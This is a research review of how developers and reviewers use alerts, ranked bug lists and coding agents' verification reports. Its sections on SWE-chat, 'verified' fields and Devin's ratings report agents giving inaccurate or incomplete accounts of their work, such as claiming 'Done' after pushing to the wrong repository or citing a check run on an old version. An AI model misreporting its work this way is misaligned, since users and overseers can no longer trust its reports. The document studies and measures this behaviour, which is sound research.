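Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts cope with streams of alerts that are mostly noise. The analysts write rules that suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. This saves effort but leaves gaps that attackers can exploit. Users of an agent might do something similar, such as ignoring every flag marked "could not confirm", however serious the claim. One organisation's rate may not be typical, though, and the survey describes coping habits without establishing how many attacks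 analysts missed because of them.

Better evidence beside each alert may help even if most alerts remain false. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tested an assistant that suggests which evidence to look at for each alert. With it, 13 people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time. In the checking rule's terms, the assistant lowered the effort of a check (c) and raised the chance that the check gave the right answer (d), without removing any false alarms. An agent's report could do the same by linking each flag to the relevant rows of a table or lines of a log. But the study was small, and people without training may benefit more than analysts who already know where to look.

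### Ranked lines for programmers looking for a bug

The alarms in alarm studies mostly signal that something is wrong, whereas a flag also shows where to look. Software engineers have tested this kind of guidance directly with fault-localisation tools, which compare the lines of code that run in failing and passing tests and rank them by how suspicious they are. Researchers usually scored these tools by how high they ranked the faulty line, assuming that a programmer would read down the list and recognise the fault on sight.

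Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested that assumption with 34 graduate students. The students had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs, one in the game Tetris and a harder one in NanoXML, a program that reads structured text files. In the main experiment, 24 students used a ranked list for one bug and ordinary debugging tools for the other. Average times were slightly shorter with the list (12:42 versus 14:14 for Tetris and 20:16 versus 22:30 for NanoXML), but neither difference was significant.

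The ten students who solved both bugs finished the Tetris task significantly faster with the list (8:51 compared with 14:28). Parnin and Orso take this as a sign that the tool helps experts. The evidence is weak because they selected these students by their performance in the experiment itself.

The students didn't use the list as the scoring method assumed. They jumped more than one position in 37% of their moves and changed direction about ten times on average. Many skipped lines that didn't fit their own idea of the cause. Of the ten who clicked on the faulty line, only one then stopped using the tool, and the others carried on for ten minutes on average. Some may have understood the fault and wanted to see related code, but the result makes it hard to believe that people generally recognise an error as soon as a tool points to it.

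The remaining ten students all used the list, but Parnin and Orso changed the rank of the faulty lines for half of them. The line in Tetris dropped from position 7 to 35, and the line in NanoXML rose from 83 to 16. Neither change had a significant effect. In Tetris, four of the five people with the worse list made up for it by visiting a line near the top that was in the same function as the bug. An agent's flag may therefore be useful even if it only gets the reader close to the error.

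With five people in each group, this experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Listing the fault at position 16 may also help almost as little as listing it at position 83, if few people read as far as 16. Xia, Bao and colleagues make both points in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*. They also report a larger test, in which 36 professional programmers each had four bugs to fix, from a set of 16 real bugs in sizeable open-source projects. One group had a list of ten lines with the fault in the top five, another had a list with the fault in positions six to ten, and the third had no list.

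| | Fault in top five | Fault in positions 6–10 | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| Average time for a successful fix | 11 minutes | 16 minutes | 26 minutes |

The differences in time were all statistically significant. They probably understate the benefit, because they leave out failed attempts, which were most common in the group without a list. One bug came from a division that wrongly dropped the fraction. None of the three people without a list fixed it, while the three with the better list fixed it in 7 to 16 minutes.

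The comparison between the two lists is the most informative for allocation. Both lists had ten lines and contained the fault, so the five-minute difference came from the fault's position in the list. The professionals read more methodically than the students had. Eighteen of 24 went through the top five lines in order, but only eight went on to the sixth. One said that if the fault wasn't in the top five he "would feel less confident on the tool".

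However, these lists were better than a real tool's. Xia and colleagues put the faults in the lists by hand, so every list included the fault, and the experiment can't show how much time a misleading list would waste. They filled the other places with random lines that the tests had run. Those lines may be easier to dismiss than a real tool's mistakes, which would tend to look suspicious.

For an agent's report, these results favour a short list with the most doubtful item first. They don't show that such a list would help people find silent defects. The programmers had a failing test, so they knew the code contained an error and could rerun the test to check a fix. The clinic manager doesn't know whether there is an error and has no test to check a fix.

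### Google's flags on bug-prone files

Bug prediction is more like a verification report because it gives advice before anyone has seen a failure. In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) deployed a bug-prediction algorithm across Google and found no identifiable change in developers' behavior.

The flags may have been reasonably good. Boyter (2015) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the algorithm they based theirs on "did pretty well in developer reviews at finding bad code". If so, accurate flags were not enough to change what people did at work. The deployment may have led to a small change that the researchers could not detect, but it still gives reason not to assume that a good score on past bugs will lead to better reviews.

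A flag on a whole file also gives a developer little to act on. She may already know that the file causes trouble, and the flag doesn't show her what to look for in the change she is reviewing. An agent's statement that "the payments code has often had bugs" gives its user much the same problem, but if the agent reports that it didn't test refunds, she knows to try one.

The researcher whom Boyter quotes expected bug prediction to be more useful in automated tools, such as one that starts with the tests most likely to fail. An agent could similarly focus its testing on the parts of its work it trusts least before handing the work over. Its user would then have fewer flags to follow, and the agent's doubts could help improve the work even if the user didn't respond to a warning.

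## What logs and surveys show about reports in everyday coding work

Researchers could see from Google's deployment what happened when people used flags in ordinary work. The everyday evidence about coding agents' reports is less direct. Logs record what agents claimed and how users replied, and surveys record how people say they check. Neither usually includes a record of where the errors were, so inferring whether a report directs reviewers to them takes some care.

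### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

The most detailed figures come from Yang and colleagues, who used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each. They excluded sessions without a usable report, and reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't reach a judgment on, which left 435. One researcher checked each report against the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established.

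Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The researchers' published scores for an automated detector imply that 484 of 2,356 individual claims, or about 21%, were unfaithful. A reader who doubted every claim in these reports because of the 37% figure would doubt nearly four faithful claims for each unfaithful one.

Yang and colleagues say that the 37% is not a rate for coding agents in general. The developers in SWE-chat work in public repositories and chose to share their logs, and sessions whose output they abandoned may have left no log. The figure may be too low even for these 435 reports, because the researchers kept a report in the total when they couldn't tell whether some of its claims were true.

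This figure also doesn't measure how often the work was faulty, since a report can misdescribe sound work or accurately describe faulty work. Measuring flag recall would require a list of the errors in the work, which these logs don't provide.

### The claims that users challenged

To find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate sample. They started with 1,221 problems that earlier researchers had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem. This left 339 claims that they could classify. (In the table, a pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which someone reviews and then merges into the program.)

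| Kind of claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the change to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request stayed as it was |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for missing sound, although no test had isolated it |
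| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

In the first example, the 225 tests did pass, but that didn't answer the question the user cared about. A reviewer who reran the tests after reading "Done" would have confirmed the report and missed the problem, whereas looking at the pull request would have revealed it in seconds.

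This sample includes a false claim only if a user noticed it, objected, and got the agent to concede. It therefore omits errors that nobody rechecked, which are the ones users most need a verification report to reveal. This filter probably also affects the percentages. A user who is wrongly told that a bug is gone finds out the next time she runs the program, but a wrong explanation of why the bug occurred may never lead to a visible problem. Overstated success may therefore dominate the sample partly because it is the easiest error to catch.

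The 69.3% describes only the unfaithful claims that users caught, and the figure could be higher or lower among all unfaithful claims. The random sample doesn't depend on users noticing unfaithful claims, but Yang and colleagues don't break it down by category.

### What happened after a challenge

Yang and colleagues also traced how users and agents dealt with 286 challenged cases. These took a median of three more user turns (single messages or bursts of messages) and 5.57 more minutes. The averages were higher, at 4.29 turns and 12.71 minutes, because a few cases ran long. A tenth of the cases took more than half an hour.

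The figure of 12.71 minutes counts only the time the agent spent responding or running commands. It leaves out the gaps before the user's next message, when she would have been reading, thinking and testing, so the human effort could be much larger or smaller.

The total also includes work that would have been needed even after an honest report. In the wrong-repository case, the agent had to find the right destination and send the change there. Somebody would still have had to do that if the agent had written "I could not update your pull request" instead of "Done". The false claim added the time the user spent discovering the problem, plus any harm from relying on the claim in the meantime. The logs don't separate these from the repair, and they don't record the harm from false claims that users believed.

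Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions, according to an AI model whose labels the researchers reviewed. But the software was often still broken, which would annoy users even if the agent had reported it accurately.

### What an agent's own checks can find

An agent can't report a failed check if its checks all pass. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often this happens with ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Their method supplies the answer key that everyday logs lack:

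1. AI judges read the log of each attempt and find the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution.
2. The judges record whether the agent then checked that solution, and whether the check turned up an error.
3. The researchers replay the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and run the official tests on the result.

The agents checked their solution in 99.53% of cases. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but checks indicated an error for only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. More checking of the same kind would be unlikely to catch the rest, since the agents already checked almost every time. Similarly, nearly all the programmers in the silent-defect experiment did extra checks, but most of the defects remained.

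Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were right, but that figure depends heavily on how hard the tasks were and shouldn't be applied to easier work. The averages in the paper imply that only about 31% of the first solutions were right, so passing the check raised the chance of being right from roughly 31% to 52%. If 85% had been right to begin with, as in the clinic analysis, an equally good check would have raised the chance to about 93%.

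We can use the same averages to estimate how many failures an honest report could have flagged. Of 100 wrong first solutions, the agents' checks expose about 61, and the agents repair about half of those (49.36%), or 30. That leaves 70 failures, 31 of which the checks had exposed. Even if the agent reported every exposed problem it had failed to fix, it would flag only 44% of the remaining failures.

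This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages over ten agents and assumes that errors the checks missed were still there at the end. It is also generous to the agents, because an agent that believes its repair worked has no reason to flag the problem. But an agent can say what it didn't check, as in "I did not test refunds", without having seen any sign of an error. Luo and colleagues studied what agents found out, not what they told their users, so their results don't show how often agents do this.

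All ten agents also ran inside the same software, Terminus-2, which may have affected how they checked.

It seems that models can be trained to check their work better. Luo and colleagues had smaller models produce a solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and then trained the smaller models on the stronger model's continuations. The smaller models then completed more tasks on TerminalBench2.1, with success rates rising by between 9.74 and 16.85 percentage points. The researchers did not measure whether the retrained models also gave users a better account of what remained doubtful.

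### A second model that reads the log

A separate system can also compare the agent's report with the log and flag claims that don't match. Yang and colleagues tested two versions, both built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The simple version was given the report, the log and the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It found 60% of the unfaithful claims, and 79% of its flags were right. The other version, FaithDetector, was also given guidance based on the categories in the table above. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were right.

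These are good flags by the standards of the earlier sections. The published scores imply that 421 of the 463 claims FaithDetector flagged were unfaithful, compared with 63 of the 1,893 it did not flag, a lift of about 27. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", and FaithDetector detected that the code used a "Load more" button.

But a system like this can only find disagreements between the report and the log, so it would miss an error like the one from the clinic's duplicate rows. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the human annotations may share some errors with the detector. And they didn't show the flags to users, so we don't know whether the flags would have changed which claims developers checked.

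### A field marked "verified"

Some agents report verification by filling in a form instead of writing a sentence. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to repair programs and placed obstacles in their way, such as files they couldn't edit or tests they couldn't read. To declare a task complete, the agent had to set a field called "verified" to true or false, depending on whether tests had passed.

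After excluding temporary faults, Chen and colleagues had 16,107 runs, in which agents set the field to true 5,674 times. An audit found evidence to support 37 of these entries and evidence against 17. The other 5,620 remained unresolved, mostly because nobody had audited them. The share of false entries could therefore be anywhere from 0.30% (17 of 5,674) to 99.35% (17 plus all 5,620 unresolved entries). Of the 54 settled entries, 31% were false, but nothing suggests that those 54 were typical.

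The audit illustrates how little a bare "true" helps someone who wants to check it. Chen and colleagues counted an entry as supported only if the agent had successfully run something relevant to the task on the version of the code it delivered. The field doesn't record what the agent ran or on which version, so an auditor has to reconstruct both from the log. An "unresolved" entry isn't necessarily unsupported, so the audit is not evidence that agents fill in the field dishonestly.

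The field can also be true after very different kinds of testing. In nine runs where a required software package was missing, GPT-5.6 Terra set the field to true after testing the code in isolation or with substitutes for the package. Its written report disclosed this limitation in eight of the nine runs. A person who read those reports would know what to recheck, but a program that read only the field would treat all nine runs like any others that had passed their tests.

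The design of a reporting form seems to affect what agents leave out. In some runs, agents could hand a blocked task to a human by filing a ticket. An AI judge rated 3,149 tickets and found that 99.7% fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress, including what it had verified. The ticket form had fields for the obstacle, the evidence, the recovery attempts and the help the agent needed, but none for progress. Chen and colleagues recommend adding prompts for saved changes, unfinished work and verification status, which would be easy to try. The judge saw only the task and the ticket, so it could not check whether the tickets were accurate.

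### Devin's green and red ratings

A company with many users could compare its agent's confidence with what happened to the work afterwards. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced a new version of the coding agent Devin that rates its confidence as green, yellow or red. The company claimed that sessions rated green were twice as likely to end in a merged pull request as those rated red.

This figure comes from the vendor's own product announcement in May 2025, which gives no counts or method. "Twice as likely" could mean 80% against 40% or 10% against 5%. The announcement also doesn't specify which rating counted when Devin's confidence changed during a session.

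Even if the figure is accurate, it measures whether people accepted the work, and people accept faulty work. For example, suppose 60 of 100 green sessions and 30 of 100 red sessions end in a merge, and six of the 60 merged changes and three of the 30 contain a bug. Green sessions are then twice as likely to end in a merge, but 10% of the merged changes in each group contain a bug. The ratings would not help a reviewer decide which merged changes to reread.

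The rating may also have caused some of the merges. Users could see it, and a reviewer who sees green may approve a change after a quick look. If everyone did this, green sessions would produce more merges even if the colours were random. Users could also give up on red sessions before opening a pull request. Task difficulty is another explanation, since a small, clearly described change is easier both to rate green and to merge.

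Devin gave ratings at the start of a session, after making a plan, and when answering questions about the code, so they were forecasts of whether it would succeed, not reports on finished work. Cognition suggested using them to choose which tasks to give Devin, and a correlation with merging is useful evidence for that purpose. A company that gives Devin only the tasks it rates green may well waste less time. But the ratings don't help a reviewer decide which file to open, because each colour covers a whole session.

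Cognition also used the ratings to decide when people should be involved. When the rating was below green, Devin asked clarifying questions. It waited for approval if it was unsure of its plan and otherwise went ahead. This could be a sensible way to allocate attention, but people look less closely early on when the rating is high, so a mistaken high rating would do more damage. The announcement gives no figures on how often work rated green turned out to be wrong.

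### How reviewers say they handle a doubt

Merge rates reflect reviewers' decisions, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on how reviewers make them. The respondents were 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. They answered the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored changes, including what they would typically do if part of a change was "probably not wrong" but they couldn't verify it in the time they had.

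| Typical response | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Block approval until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The remaining 5% or so said it varied. All the differences are statistically significant except the one for asking another reviewer. About 41% of respondents chose a stricter response for AI-authored changes, 47% were equally strict with both, and 12% were more lenient with AI-authored changes.

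These answers matter for verification reports because "probably not wrong, but I couldn't verify it" is very close to what an honest flag means. The survey asked about reviewers' own doubts, so the results may not carry over exactly to doubts that an agent reports. If reviewers respond to both in the same way, they may block changes from an agent that flags an unconfirmed step and approve changes from one that writes "all tests pass." Developers who want their changes merged would then have a reason to prefer the less candid agent.

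### Caution or distrust of sound work?

The stricter response could be justified even if AI doesn't write worse code. Under the checking rule, a doubt deserves more effort if a missed error would do more harm, and a bug takes longer to repair when nobody can explain the code. Respondents were more likely to name unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change (29.3%) than of a human-authored one (14.6%). They were also less likely to seek clarification from the person who had prompted the AI (50.0%) than from a human author (70.9%), perhaps because the person who prompted the AI may not know the answer.

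Asking for more evidence is also less attractive if the AI will produce it. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." This could explain why requests for evidence fell while blocking rose. For human-authored changes, 41.0% of respondents said tests usually convince them that a change is ready, compared with only 23.8% for AI-authored changes. The share who relied on their own reasoning about the critical cases rose from 28.5% to 55.2%.

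This could be called distrust because the question described the doubt in the same words for both kinds of change. A reviewer who blocks one and approves the other may be reacting to the author rather than the evidence. Rahman and colleagues themselves warn that always requiring extra checks of AI-authored work could waste effort and hold back changes that someone has already validated properly.

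The survey can't settle this because it contained no actual code, and a false rejection rate can only be calculated from changes known to be sound or faulty. Blocking a change "until resolved" also only delays it, so a sound change that goes through the next day has had an unnecessary check but has not been falsely rejected.

### What stated intentions can show

Because the same people answered both sets of questions, the differences can't be due to one group of reviewers being stricter than the other. The survey is good evidence of which standards reviewers endorse, but weaker evidence of what they do when they are busy. Seeing the two kinds of change side by side may also have led people to contrast them, so Rahman and colleagues recommend that future experiments vary the order of the questions or assign each person to only one kind of change.

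Developers appear to be less strict in practice. Rahman and colleagues cite studies of code repositories in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review. They also describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

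This doesn't refute the survey, because a label on a small revision tells a reviewer much less than a real pull request, where the reviewer may know that the submitter never read the code. But a bare "written by AI" label is a kind of blanket caveat, and the experiment gives no evidence that the label made developers more careful.

Survey respondents named about as many ways of verifying difficult logic for AI-authored changes (2.90 on average) as for human-authored ones (3.03). But for AI-authored changes, they were more likely to run or inspect tests and to rewrite part of the code themselves. When they ranked eight review activities by time spent, running the code rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-authored changes to 4.91 for AI-authored ones, while working out the intent from the description fell from 2.98 to 4.01. The ranks are relative, so they don't show whether total review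 time changed. They also don't show which parts of a change people inspected.

The drop for the description is a problem for anyone who hopes to guide reviewers with a written report, because the description is the natural place to put one. Still, about 36% of reviewers wanted a summary of what AI had generated and what a person had edited, compared with 12% for human-authored changes, and 34% wanted someone to state that they could explain and maintain the code.

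### Researchers' confidence in their own checks

Observing which items people check can be hard, but asking them how confident they are that they checked well is a poor substitute, according to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026). The study analysed 506 accounts by researchers who write code, mostly at American universities. Each person described one recent task, explained how they had judged the AI's output, and rated their confidence in the tool, in their ability to do the task alone, and in their evaluation of the output.

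Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code. Far fewer mentioned reading it (19.4%), running a set of tests (2.8%) or asking a colleague to look (2.0%). People's confidence in their evaluation was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves. It was not reliably associated with the checking strategies they described. So a person could feel surer of her review because she trusted the tool, without having looked any harder for errors.

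Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced ones did the reverse. The strategies they described varied little with experience. An answer of "very confident" could therefore reflect a newcomer's trust in the AI or an experienced programmer's trust in their own judgment, and it wouldn't show which lines either had examined.

The survey's finding of no link between confidence and checking is less conclusive than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues tested only the five most common strategies individually for a link with confidence, so the survey doesn't show whether people who used tests or consulted a colleague were more confident. It took place in July and August 2025, and most respondents used ChatGPT, not an agent that delivers finished work with a report. The categories are also broad. Someone who ran the code on a dozen awkward inputs would be counted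 the same way as someone who ran it once and saw no error message, although the first person has a much better reason to be confident.
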